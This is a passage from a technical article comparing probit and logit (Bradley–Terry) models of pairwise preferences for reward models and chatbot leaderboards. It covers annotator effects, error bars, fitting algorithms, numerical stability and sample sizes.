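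The variances and correlations are harder to interpret. Because many covariance matrices produce the same $v_{ij}$, Ameli and colleagues interpret the $v_{ij}$ instead, which they describe as unique and identifiable. But the votes depend on $v_{ij}$ only through the ratio. The two probit models in the earlier table have the same ratios, yet the variances for the pairs AB, BC and AC are 2, 2 and 2 in one model and 1.28, 2.88 and 2 in the other. The same problem arises with the logistic curve. Fixing the zero points and the overall scale doesn't remove the ambiguity.

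Limiting the model to three factors may remove this ambiguity. The theorem covers unrestricted covariance matrices, and after a change in the spacing of the scores, three factors usually cannot produce the variances needed to restore all the ratios. But then the estimates depend on the assumed factor structure as well as on the votes, and another structure that fits almost as well could give different correlations. An estimated correlation between two chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people like or dislike them for the same reasons. Chatbot Arena could get better evidence by asking some users to rank three answers.

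## Answers that share an annotator

An annotator who dislikes long answers tends to reject them in every comparison, so twenty labels from that person usually contain less information than one label from each of twenty people. The standard loss for a reward model or a leaderboard treats every label as a separate observation, whichever link it uses. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out that the usual training objective drops the index that records who gave each label.

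An annotator's general enthusiasm for the answers does not affect which one they choose, because it raises both scores equally and cancels when the scores are subtracted. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that, for the same reason, a model of pairs cannot include a judge's age on its own, but it can include an interaction, such as the extra appeal of Barcelona to students who know Spanish. Annotator effects therefore matter when they favour one option over the other, as a preference for short answers or a habit of picking the answer on the left does.

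### An annotator effect under each link

Let $a$ be the score difference between A and B for an annotator with average tastes. Let $u_j$ be annotator $j$'s personal leaning towards A, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. In the probit model this annotator chooses A when $a+u_j+e>0$, where $e$ is a new standard normal error for each comparison. Across all annotators, $u_j+e$ is normal with variance $1+\tau^2$, so A's overall win rate is

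$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right).$$

The average over annotators is also a probit curve, but with a smaller score difference. *A Family of Generalized Linear Models for Repeated Measures* (2011) credits the derivation to Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988).

If $a=1$ and $\tau=1$, an annotator with average tastes chooses A 84 percent of the time, but A wins only 76 percent of comparisons across all annotators. A model without annotator effects fits the 76 percent, so it estimates a score difference of 0.71 rather than 1.

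The logit model requires the average of $\sigma(a+u_j)$ over the normal distribution of $u_j$. *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011) notes that this average typically has no closed form, so an analyst has to approximate it or compute it numerically. On the matched scale, with $a$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1.702 logit units, numerical integration gives a drop from 84.6 to 75.9 percent, almost the same as under probit. A computer evaluates one such integral in a fraction of a second, so the lack of a closed form is only a minor inconvenience here.

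The average of many logistic curves is also not logistic. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) shows that the size of the correction depends on the score difference. In this example, averaging multiplies the log odds by 0.66 when the options' scores are nearly equal, by 0.68 when they differ by one probit unit, and by 0.75 when they differ by three. Under the probit model, averaging multiplies every score difference by 0.71. So a logit model that is exactly right for each annotator is slightly wrong for their pooled labels, while a probit model can be right for both.

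Changing the distribution of the annotator effects can restore the closed form. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews the "bridge" distribution that Wang and Louis proposed in 2003. Averaging a logit model over bridge effects gives another logit model, with every coefficient multiplied by the same constant between 0 and 1. But this works for a single random effect per annotator, and modeling an annotator's separate tastes for length, tone and formatting requires several.

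### How much a repeated answer is worth

Suppose that long and short answers are equally popular on average, and that annotators' leanings $u_j$ towards long answers have $\tau=1$ under the probit model. The annotators' rates of choosing the long answer, $\Phi(u_j)$, are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of one third.

If each annotator supplies $m$ labels and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall win rate is larger than for independent labels by a factor of

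$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula for benchmark questions grouped by subject, but the formula also applies to labels grouped by annotator. With 20 labels per annotator, the factor is 7.3. A hundred annotators would then supply 2,000 labels with as much information as about 270 independent labels, and the standard error of the win rate would be 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.1.

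This is a strong effect, and every comparison in the example is the same choice between long and short. Labels on unrelated prompts should be less correlated. But a commercial annotator may supply a thousand labels, and then even a correlation of 0.01 increases the variance elevenfold.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Seven annotators each judged 20 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair by a reasoning model. The main analysis allowed for differences between annotators as well as between story pairs, and found no statistically significant overall preference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. As a sensitivity check, the researchers also resampled only the story pairs, which ignores the differences between annotators. GPT-5 won more than half of the overall votes in at least 99.9 percent of these samples.

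In 12 of the study's 18 comparisons, votes varied more between annotators than between story pairs. For overall preference, votes on the same story pair had a correlation of only 0.03. By the formula above, with seven votes per pair, that correlation increases the variance by just 18 percent, so resampling the pairs corrected for the smaller source of correlation. Seven annotators are also too few to measure differences between annotators well by any method.

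### Six universities and 303 students

Cattelan illustrates models for dependent answers with a survey at the Vienna University of Economics. For each of the 15 pairs of six universities, 303 students were asked where they would prefer to spend a semester abroad, and they could answer "no preference". One pair had 91 missing answers, which leaves 4,454 answers across all pairs.

Her first model is a probit model that treats the 4,454 answers as independent. In the second, each student has a perceived value for each university, which stays the same in all that student's comparisons. These values follow the correlated probit model of the previous section, and each comparison adds a new error.

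The two fits use different units. The table puts them on a common scale by dividing the second set of scores and standard errors by the standard deviation of the error difference between each university and Stockholm, whose score is zero. This treats those standard deviations as known, so the second set of standard errors is approximate.

| University | Score, independent answers | Standard error | Score, student effects | Standard error |
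|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1.00 | 0.043 | 1.08 | 0.070 |
| Paris | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| Barcelona | 0.33 | 0.041 | 0.33 | 0.060 |
| St. Gallen | 0.32 | 0.040 | 0.29 | 0.064 |
| Milan | 0.24 | 0.041 | 0.25 | 0.060 |

The scores barely change and the order stays the same, but the standard errors grow by roughly half. Most of the random error in the first model comes from stable differences in taste between students. In the comparison of London with Stockholm, these differences account for 88 percent of the error variance in the second model.

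The larger uncertainty affects at least one conclusion. Assuming independence, Cattelan finds that St. Gallen scores significantly higher than Milan, by 1.98 standard errors. When students compared the two directly, 140 chose St. Gallen and 135 chose Milan. In the second model, the difference is only 0.04 on the scale of that pair's own errors. If its standard error is about 0.06, like the others in the table, there is no real evidence that either school is more popular.

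Linked answers also provide some of the information about correlations that pairwise win rates lack. If half of a group always ranks three options A, B, C and the other half always ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone answered at random. An analyst who can see which answers came from the same person can tell the two cases apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. This presumably applies when nobody can link one person's answers, since a student who compares all 15 pairs almost provides a ranking.

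As with rankings, the answers don't fully determine the correlations. Cattelan gives two sets that fit the survey equally well. The correlation between Paris and St. Gallen is −0.50 in one and −0.69 in the other.

### Random effects and pairwise likelihood

The second model is a random-effects model, which treats each judge's tastes as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution along with the scores. The same approach works with the logit link. Böckenholt (2001), cited by Cattelan, adds a normally distributed personal term to each option's score and puts the result into the logistic curve. Lancaster and Quade's 1983 logit model allows correlation only when a judge compares the same pair more than once, so it would miss a judge's general dislike of long answers.

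Both versions are difficult to fit by maximum likelihood, because the likelihood requires the probability of each judge's whole set of answers. In the probit version of the university survey, this probability is a 15-dimensional normal integral for each student, which can be rearranged into a five-dimensional one.

Cattelan instead proposes pairwise likelihood, where "pairwise" refers to pairs of answers, each itself a comparison of two options. The method calculates the joint probability of each pair of answers from the same judge and multiplies these probabilities together. Under the probit link, each factor needs only a two-dimensional normal probability. The estimates approach the true values as the number of judges grows, provided the number of comparisons per judge stays limited.

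Each answer enters the product many times, so the usual standard errors would be too small. The analyst corrects them by measuring how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between judges, which is valid because different judges answer independently.

Cattelan tested pairwise likelihood on simulated data from 100 judges and four options. In the simpler of two settings, it did about as well as full maximum likelihood. In the harder one, which also let a judge's view of an option depend on what it was paired with, its largest average bias was 16.1 percent. Another established method, which first estimates correlations between answers and then fits the model to them, had a bias of up to 44.1 percent. Full maximum likelihood was the most accurate, although the software sometimes stopped before finding a proper maximum. Nominal 95 percent intervals for the variances and covariances from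 pairwise likelihood contained the true value only 91 to 94 percent of the time, so intervals may be slightly too narrow even when the model allows for annotators.

### Annotator terms for a large crowd

The university model estimates a covariance for every pair of options, which would be impractical for thousands of texts. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, let options with similar features share information. They use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that give similar values to similar inputs. Their model splits annotator $j$'s score for option $x$ into a consensus and a personal part:

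$$f_j(x)=t(x)+\sum_{c} w_{jc}\,v_c(x).$$

The function $t$ is the consensus, each $v_c$ is a pattern of taste, such as a liking for science fiction, and $w_{jc}$ measures how strongly annotator $j$ shares that pattern. The estimate for an annotator with few labels stays close to the consensus.

Simpson and Gurevych chose the probit link because of the shrinkage formula. The fitted model gives an estimated difference $\hat d$ between two options' scores and a variance $V$ for the uncertainty about that difference. If the uncertainty is approximately normal, the predicted win rate is $\Phi(\hat d/\sqrt{1+V})$. The algebra is the same as for annotator effects, with uncertainty about the scores in place of variation between people. Fitting the model requires approximations under either link, but a logistic link would need a further one to compute the predicted win rate.

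They tested it on people's choices between types of sushi. The table gives the accuracy of predictions for individuals. All three methods use the probit link.

| Training data | One score per item for everyone | Separate model for each person | Crowd model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 pairs each, 10 items | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people, 20 pairs each, 10 items | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people, 10 pairs each, 100 items | 65% | 75% | 76% |

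Pooling everyone's answers loses a lot when tastes differ this much, and sharing information between people helps most when each has supplied very few labels. The benefit was smaller on a second task, in which 1,442 crowd workers judged which of two arguments was more convincing. The crowd model predicted the consensus with 79 percent accuracy and individual workers' choices with 72 percent, compared with 77 and 71 percent for the pooled model. A method based on Bradley–Terry scored 75 and 69 percent, but it treated all disagreement as error, so the gap is not evidence about whether the probit or logit link is better. These results, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest because the model represented each argument by averaged word vectors and other linguistic features that a modern language model would replace.

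More recently, Raj added annotator terms to a finished reward model, using ratings from 0 to 100 by 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. For each person, the method fits a straight line from the model's reward to that person's ratings, then pulls the line's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly when the person's own estimate is less precise. This reduced the typical error in predicting ratings by 8.58 percent but left accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.34 percent. That accuracy could hardly have changed, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. Much of the gain came from the offsets, which cancel in a comparison, so the result is weaker evidence about preference labels than about ratings.

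People within a demographic group still differ, so group terms cannot fully replace terms for individuals. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds terms for a rater's age, ethnicity and political group to a Bradley–Terry model with ties, which lets a leaderboard reweight its raters to match the population. When Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with six characteristics of the raters, only a relationship with gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8 percent of the variance in one of them.

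### Corrections that work under either link

An analyst who only wants honest error bars can keep the ordinary logit or probit scores and change how the standard errors are computed. *CoArena* (2026), a design for a public leaderboard of AI agents, does this for Bradley–Terry scores. For each of $G$ judges, let $c_g$ be the total pull of that judge's labels on the scores, and let $H$ be the curvature of the loss. The estimated covariance matrix of the scores is

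$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}c_g c_g^{\top}\Big)H^{-1}.$$

A judge's deviations from the model add up and increase the estimated variance when they all favour the same option, but partly cancel when they are unrelated. Switching to the probit model changes only the formulas for the pulls and the curvature.

The correction needs enough judges, so *CoArena* publishes an interval only if there are more judges than scores to estimate. In its invented example of five agents and 211 votes, the leaderboard would show intervals if 211 people had each voted once, but not if three people had cast all the votes.

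Resampling by annotator is an alternative. The analyst draws annotators at random with replacement, keeps all the labels from each one drawn, refits the model and repeats the process many times. The spread of the fitted scores measures their uncertainty under either link. *JudgmentBench* (2026) adds a second stage that resamples each annotator's own evaluations. For a large reward model, each repetition requires another training run, so this method may be practical only for evaluating a model that is already trained.

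Neither correction changes the scores, which can be badly wrong if a few people supply most of the labels. Suppose 50 annotators give 20 labels each and are evenly divided between long and short answers, while one more annotator gives 1,000 labels and chooses the long answer 90 percent of the time. Long answers win 70 percent of the pooled comparisons. The probit model puts them 0.52 ahead and the logit model 0.85, each on its own scale, although the other 50 annotators have no overall preference. Resampling by annotator would reveal the problem, because about 36 percent of the samples would leave out the prolific annotator. A model with annotator terms would attribute most of the imbalance to that person's taste. Giving each annotator the same total weight is cruder but would also reduce the win rate, to 50.8 percent.

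All of these methods require a record of who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which studied how the choice of annotators affects evaluations of language models as judges, found that two of the four datasets it examined no longer had that information.

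## What each model costs to fit

The logit model is often recommended for its convenience. How much computation it saves depends on whether the task is ranking fifty chatbots on a leaderboard, training a neural reward model, running a Bayesian analysis or modelling a choice among ten options.

### Scores for a fixed list of options

On a leaderboard, each comparison adds $\log G(m)$ to the log-likelihood, where $m$ is the difference between two free scores. The second derivative of this term is $-\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ under the logit link and $-h(m)\,(m+h(m))$ under the probit link, where $h(m)=\varphi(m)/\Phi(m)$ is the pull of the label. Both are negative for every $m$, in the probit case because the pull of a wrong label exceeds the size of its margin, by the earlier bound. Both log-likelihoods are therefore concave, so a fitting algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

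Both links also need data in which a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. With such data, spreading the scores without limit drives the probability of some observed win to zero under either link, so the best scores are finite. Ford proved this for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, cite similar results for a general class of links that includes the probit. Real data can easily lack such chains. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, had to drop three of 66 vervet monkeys before he could rank the others by dominance.

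The logit link has one clear advantage here, a very simple way of finding the scores. Let $\pi_i=e^{s_i}$ be the strength of option $i$, $w_{ij}$ its number of wins over $j$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of times the two met. At the best fit, each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. Zermelo divided this equation by the strength to get an update, and Newman rearranged the same equation differently. With $q_{ij}$ short for $1/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, the two updates are:

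$$\text{Zermelo: }\ \pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j q_{ij}\,n_{ij}},\qquad \text{Newman: }\ \pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j q_{ij}\,\pi_j\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j q_{ij}\,w_{ji}}.$$

Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C ten times. A beats B 7 times and C 8 times, and B beats C 6 times. Every strength starts at 1. A has 15 wins, so Zermelo's update gives it a strength of $15/(10/2+10/2)=1.5$. Using A's new strength, it then gives B $9/(10/2.5+10/2)=1$ and C $6/(10/2.5+10/2)=0.667$. Newman's update, also starting from 1, gives A $(15/2)/(5/2)=3$, then B 1.4 and C 0.852. The table shows how the fitted odds that A beats C change.

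| Passes through the list | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 3.82 |
| 3 | 3.40 | 3.78 |
| Final value | 3.79 | 3.79 |

In Newman's tests on artificial tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's update needed an average of 1,270 passes to converge and the new update needed 12. On real data without ties, the new update was from 3.4 times (plays in American football) to 41 times (judgements of age from photographs) faster.

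The faster update works only if the analyst changes one strength at a time. Suppose A has beaten B three times and lost once. If both strengths change at once, Newman's formula turns a ratio $r=\pi_A/\pi_B$ into $9/r$. Starting from 1, the ratio alternates between 9 and 1 and never reaches the correct value of 3. Updating A and then B gives 3 on the first pass. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that, in general, simultaneous updates can fail to converge, while sequential updates always converge from a starting point close enough to the solution. Fang and colleagues trace the risk of failure to schedules that are nearly bipartite, meaning that the options form two groups and almost every comparison is between the groups.

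If the chains of wins are incomplete, Newman suggests giving each option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent of average strength. Under the logit link, this is the same as putting a uniform prior on each option's chance of beating the average option. Under the probit link, the two differ, because the uniform prior becomes a standard normal prior on the score, while the imaginary results give a prior proportional to $\Phi(s)\Phi(-s)$. Either prior keeps the scores finite. With the imaginary results included, Newman's update took 185 passes on the artificial tournaments instead of 12, still far fewer than the 1,560 for Zermelo's.

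Another shortcut depends on the logistic formula. Imagine a walker who moves between options, stepping from $i$ to $j$ at a rate proportional to the chance that $j$ beats $i$. Under the logit model,

$$\pi_i\cdot\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\pi_j\cdot\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j},$$

so if the walker's time at each option is proportional to its strength, the flows between any two options balance. An analyst can therefore estimate the chances from the data and read off the strengths from the walker's long-run position. Fang and colleagues review several methods of this kind, which they call spectral. The balance fails under the probit link.

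Probit fitting has an update that is nearly as easy to understand as Zermelo's, though none as short. If the analyst could see the perceived difference behind each label, ordinary least squares would fit the scores. The expected value of that unseen difference is the current margin plus the label's pull, $m+h(m)$. Each pass fills in these expected values and refits the scores by least squares. On the 30 comparisons above, the first pass takes the score difference between A and C from zero to 0.48, 59 percent of the way to its final value of 0.82. Zermelo's first pass covers 61 percent of the distance on the logit scale, and Newman's covers 95 percent.

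In practice most analysts would use neither and would instead use a standard regression routine, with one row of data per comparison containing $+1$ for one option and $-1$ for the other. Such routines typically use Newton's method or a similar method, which works with both links. Newman notes that Newton's method is usually the fastest choice for short lists, although the time for each iteration grows with the cube of the number of options. For the 129 chatbots in the Chatbot Arena study, each iteration takes a few million operations, or a fraction of a second on a laptop.

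Gradient methods also work the same way with both links. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, fitted both models by stochastic gradient descent to students' rankings of one another's course projects. When they added a reliability for each grader, the problem was no longer jointly concave in scores and reliabilities under either link, so they alternated between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities. Even Zermelo's update may have little advantage over gradient descent. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, treats the update as one of a family of algorithms that replace a difficult likelihood with a simpler function lying below it. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, prove that these algorithms converge at the same rate as well-tuned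 gradient descent, up to a constant factor. The rate depends mainly on how well the schedule connects the options. So on a fixed list, the logit model is faster to fit mainly because of Newman's update, and the difference matters for lists of many thousands of options.

### A reward model trained by gradient descent

The choice between probit and logit has a negligible effect on the computation needed to train a neural reward model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on one pair of 500-token answers takes roughly $5\times10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. Computing the loss from the pair's margin takes perhaps a hundred operations with a probit link and fewer with a logit link.

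The probit loss needs more care with rounding than the logit loss. If a program computes $\Phi(m)$ from the error function, as $\tfrac12\big(1+\operatorname{erf}(m/\sqrt2)\big)$, the sum rounds to zero when the margin $m$ is large and negative, because the error function is then so close to $-1$. This happens below a margin of about −5.5 in 32-bit arithmetic and about −8.4 in 64-bit arithmetic. The logarithm is then minus infinity, the gradient becomes infinite or undefined, and one such pair can ruin the update for every weight in the network.

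If the scores were right and the errors normal, a margin of −5.5 would occur about twice in 100 million comparisons between options that far apart. But a confident reward model can easily produce one when it meets a mislabelled pair. The cure is to take out the part that shrinks so fast and handle its logarithm exactly:

$$\log\Phi(m)=-\frac{m^2}{2}+\log\!\Big(\tfrac12\operatorname{erfcx}\big(-m/\sqrt2\big)\Big),\qquad \frac{\varphi(m)}{\Phi(m)}=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\operatorname{erfcx}(-m/\sqrt2)}.$$

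The function $\operatorname{erfcx}(x)=e^{x^2}\big(1-\operatorname{erf}(x)\big)$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, so it does not round to zero. At a margin of −20, the first formula gives a loss of 203.9 and the second gives a pull of 20.05. SciPy and PyTorch both provide `log_ndtr`, which computes the logarithm of the normal cumulative distribution function.

The logit loss has a similar numerical problem at more extreme margins. Computing $\log(1+e^{-m})$ directly in 32-bit arithmetic overflows at a margin of about −89 logit units, so software usually computes it as $\max(-m,0)+\log(1+e^{-|m|})$. With stable routines for both losses, a developer can change the link with one line of code. The probit gradient is still large at extreme margins, because the model itself produces it.

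### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analysis estimates the whole distribution of plausible scores given the data, called the posterior, instead of a single best set of scores. It starts from a prior distribution, usually normal, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Normal priors are mathematically easy to combine with normal errors, and this has been the main technical argument for the probit model.

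In 1993 Albert and Chib published a sampler that exploits the match. It uses the same unseen perceived differences as the least-squares method above, but draws them at random. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per comparison, $+1$ for the winner and $-1$ for the loser, and let $\Sigma$ be the prior covariance of the scores. The sampler alternates between two steps:

1. For each comparison, draw a perceived difference $z$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the current margin, restricted to positive values because the winner must have seemed better.
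2. Draw all the scores together from a normal distribution with covariance $V=(\Sigma^{-1}+X^\top X)^{-1}$ and mean $VX^\top z$.

After many rounds, the draws of the scores follow the posterior. The matrix $V$ depends only on the schedule, so the computer calculates it only once.

For 20 years the logit model had no equally simple counterpart. Polson, Scott and Windle supplied one in 2013 by rewriting the logistic function as an average of bell curves:

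$$\sigma(m)=\tfrac12\,e^{m/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega m^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $p$ is the density of what they named the Pólya–Gamma distribution. Once $\omega$ is fixed, the right-hand side has the form of a normal density in $m$. The sampler draws an $\omega$ for each comparison from a Pólya–Gamma distribution that depends on the current margin, then draws the scores from a normal distribution with covariance $(\Sigma^{-1}+X^\top\Omega X)^{-1}$, where $\Omega$ is the diagonal matrix of these values.

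The Pólya–Gamma sampler for the logit model has to recompute the covariance in every round, because $\Omega$ changes, and this becomes slow with thousands of options. Albert and Chib's sampler for the probit model avoids this recomputation, but it draws a separate value for every label, while the Pólya–Gamma sampler can combine all comparisons of the same two options into a single draw. The Chatbot Arena data contain about 1.09 million decisive votes on at most 3,455 different pairs, so each round would need at most 3,455 draws for the logit model and over a million for the probit model. The logit model is therefore probably faster to sample for a leaderboard of this kind.

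If the priors on the strengths are independent gamma distributions, the logit model has an even simpler sampler that needs no matrices, which Fang and colleagues attribute to Caron and Doucet. For each pair, it draws a gamma variable with shape $n_{ij}$ and rate $\pi_i+\pi_j$. It then draws each strength from a gamma distribution whose shape is the prior shape plus the option's wins, and whose rate is the prior rate plus the sum of the gamma variables for the pairs that include that option. However, an analyst cannot use independent priors to encode a belief that two similar options have similar scores. For a prior that encodes this belief, the analyst can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general sampler that uses the gradient of the posterior and works with either link.

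Online rating systems need an answer faster than a sampler can give it. TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each player and adjusts them after every match. Suppose A and B both start with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error difference also has variance 1. The perceived difference then has variance 3. If A wins, A's mean rises by

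$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{\varphi(0)}{\Phi(0)}=0.46,$$

B's falls by the same amount, and both standard deviations fall from 1 to 0.89. These means and standard deviations are exact for a single match. The approximation is to treat the two players' skills after the match as normal and independent, although in the true posterior they are correlated and slightly skewed. Expectation propagation, the method behind TrueSkill, can also return to earlier results and redo each adjustment using the others until the numbers settle. With the logit link, each adjustment would require a few one-dimensional numerical integrals, which are inconvenient to program but add little computing time.

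### CUPID's case for the probit link

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) gives recent reasons for choosing probit. CUPID helps a person find the language model that suits them best. It shows them answers from two models at a time, asks which they prefer, and updates its estimate of how much they would like each model in the pool. It favours models whose estimated score is high or still very uncertain, so it needs a measure of uncertainty as well as an estimate. The scores have a Gaussian-process prior, under which models with similar abilities tend to get similar scores. Chu and Ghahramani combined such priors with the probit link for preference data in 2005.

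Nguyen and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry models mainly yield point estimates and offer limited support for principled measures of uncertainty. They say the probit link follows naturally from normal errors, combines easily with a Gaussian process and gives well-calibrated uncertainty, which matters when the user will answer only a few questions. They do not cite an experiment comparing the two links in support of this.

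The first claim is hard to defend, since all the logit samplers described above produce full posteriors. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that CUPID's exact posterior is intractable even with the probit link. They use a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable scores and substitutes a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. This requires only the first two derivatives of the log-likelihood, which are simple under both links. They take the method from a 1998 paper by Williams and Barber, who developed it for the logistic link.

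A small example suggests that the approximation matters more than the link. Suppose the score difference between two models has a standard normal prior, and the user prefers the first model once. On the matched scale, the Laplace approximation gives an estimate of 0.51 for the difference under either link, while the exact posterior mean is 0.56 under both.

CUPID uses predicted win rates to update its estimate of what the user wants, so it does benefit from the closed formula that led Simpson and Gurevych to choose probit. The formula is $\Phi(\hat d/\sqrt{1+V})$, where $\hat d$ is the estimated score difference and $V$ is its variance. A standard approximation for the logit link, $\sigma\big(\hat d/\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}\big)$, is almost as convenient. In the earlier example of averaging over annotators, where $\hat d$ and $\sqrt V$ are both 1.702 logit units, the approximation gives 76.2 percent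 and numerical integration gives 75.9 percent.

A better argument for probit in this setting, which CUPID does not use, is that with a normal prior the exact posterior belongs to a known family of skewed normal distributions. This posterior is the distribution of the scores given that a set of normal variables, one per comparison, are all positive. Durante showed in 2019 how to use this fact for ordinary probit regression, including how to draw independent samples from the posterior. The calculation requires a normal probability with one dimension per comparison, so it is practical for perhaps a few hundred comparisons. A system that asks one user a few dozen questions could use this method, which has no equivalent for the logit link.

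### Choices among many options

The logit model extends easily to choices from larger sets. For ten options, the formula given earlier, known in machine learning as the softmax, needs only ten exponentials and a sum. A complete ranking can be treated as a series of such choices, in which a judge picks the best option, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the Plackett–Luce model. Newman's faster update also extends to larger sets. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports that this version needed about 5 to 400 times fewer iterations than Zermelo's, depending on the dataset.

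Under the probit model, option $i$ wins among $K$ options if its perceived value exceeds every other, which is a condition on $K-1$ error differences. If the errors are independent, the probability of winning is a one-dimensional integral. For each possible perceived value of the winner, the integrand multiplies the probabilities that each rival falls below it, and the integral averages this product over the winner's distribution. Correlated errors instead require a normal integral with $K-1$ dimensions. With three options, software can evaluate the two-dimensional integral directly. For larger sets, the usual method is GHK simulation, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane.

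Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Return to three options with equal scores, where the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and C is independent of both. C is best if $x=e_A-e_C$ and $y=e_B-e_C$ are both negative. Each has variance 2 and their correlation is 0.9, so one can write them in terms of independent standard normal variables $u$ and $v$ as

$$x=1.414\,u,\qquad y=1.273\,u+0.616\,v.$$

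The simulation then proceeds as follows:

1. The condition $x<0$ requires $u<0$, which has probability 0.5.
2. Draw a value of $u$ from the part of the normal distribution below zero, for example −0.674.
3. Given this draw, $y<0$ requires $v<1.273\times0.674/0.616=1.39$, which has probability 0.918.
4. Multiply the two probabilities to get 0.459.

Averaging the results over repeated new draws converges to the exact answer, 0.428. With more options, the computer draws $v$ below its limit, finds the probability for the next difference given both draws, and continues through the last difference.

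A cruder simulation draws all the errors and counts how often C comes out best, but in this example it needs about 42 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Its estimate also jumps whenever a small change in the scores alters one of the simulated winners. The GHK estimate changes smoothly if the analyst reuses the same random numbers, and gradient methods need that smoothness. Even with GHK, using too few draws biases the fit, because the logarithm of a noisy average is slightly too low on average.

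The probit model's extra computation is considerable in a classical study with many observations and large choice sets. It matters less for a reward model trained on rankings of four answers, because even a thousand GHK draws per ranking would take very little computation compared with running the network on four long texts. Specifying the covariances between answers that were not in the training data is harder.

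### How many comparisons each link needs

Labels usually cost more than computing time, so precision per comparison may matter more than fitting speed. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, prove for both links that the error in an estimated score is approximately normal if the list of options is long and each meets many others. The variance of this error is one divided by the total Fisher information of the comparisons that involve that option. An analyst can therefore work out in advance how many comparisons a given precision requires. The table shows the number needed for a standard error of 0.1 probit units on the matched scale, assuming that all the opponents are at the same distance from the option.

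| Distance to opponents (probit units) | Comparisons needed, logit | Comparisons needed, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 157 |
| 1 | 265 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,110 | 763 |
| 3 | 5,770 | 6,860 |
| 4 | 31,300 | 177,000 |

Probit needs fewer comparisons than logit when options are one or two units apart, but many more when they are four units apart. These figures assume that each model is true, so they do not mean that switching links extracts more information from the same labels. Under both models, it is better to compare options of similar quality, because an option compared only with others two units away needs several times as many comparisons.

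The theory also limits how widely the scores may spread as the list grows. Let $M$ be the gap between the best and worst options, measured in each model's own units. In the proof by Han and colleagues, a factor that must stay small relative to the amount of data grows like $e^{6M}$ for logit and $M^6e^{3M^2}$ for probit. The permitted gap therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of opponents per option under logit, but only like the square root of that logarithm under probit. The probit limit is tighter because the normal distribution has a thin tail, which makes upsets between widely separated options so rare that the results give almost no information about the exact distance between them. The conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary, and the constants are much too large to be useful for planning a study.

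These formulas apply when every option has its own score. Fang and colleagues describe inference for Bradley–Terry models with added features as largely undeveloped, and a neural reward model is a more complicated model of that kind. There is no comparable formula for the error bars on its rewards under either link, so a developer who wants them would have to train several models on resampled data.

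## When the choice of model changes the ranking

Readers of a leaderboard mainly want to know which options are better, and a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers needs only their order. The probit and logit models can assign different score gaps and still rank the options in the same order. Whether their rankings agree depends largely on which pairs of options annotators compare.

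### When annotators compare every pair equally often

Suppose annotators compare each pair of options $n$ times. The Bradley–Terry scores make each option's expected wins equal its actual wins, $W_i$, so

$$\frac{W_i}{n}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j}\sigma(s_i-s_j)-\frac12.$$

The last expression adds an imaginary comparison of option $i$ with itself, which contributes $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, and subtracts it again. The sum then runs over the same list for every option, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of $s_i$ each time. An option with more wins therefore has a higher score, so the logit model ranks the options by their win totals.

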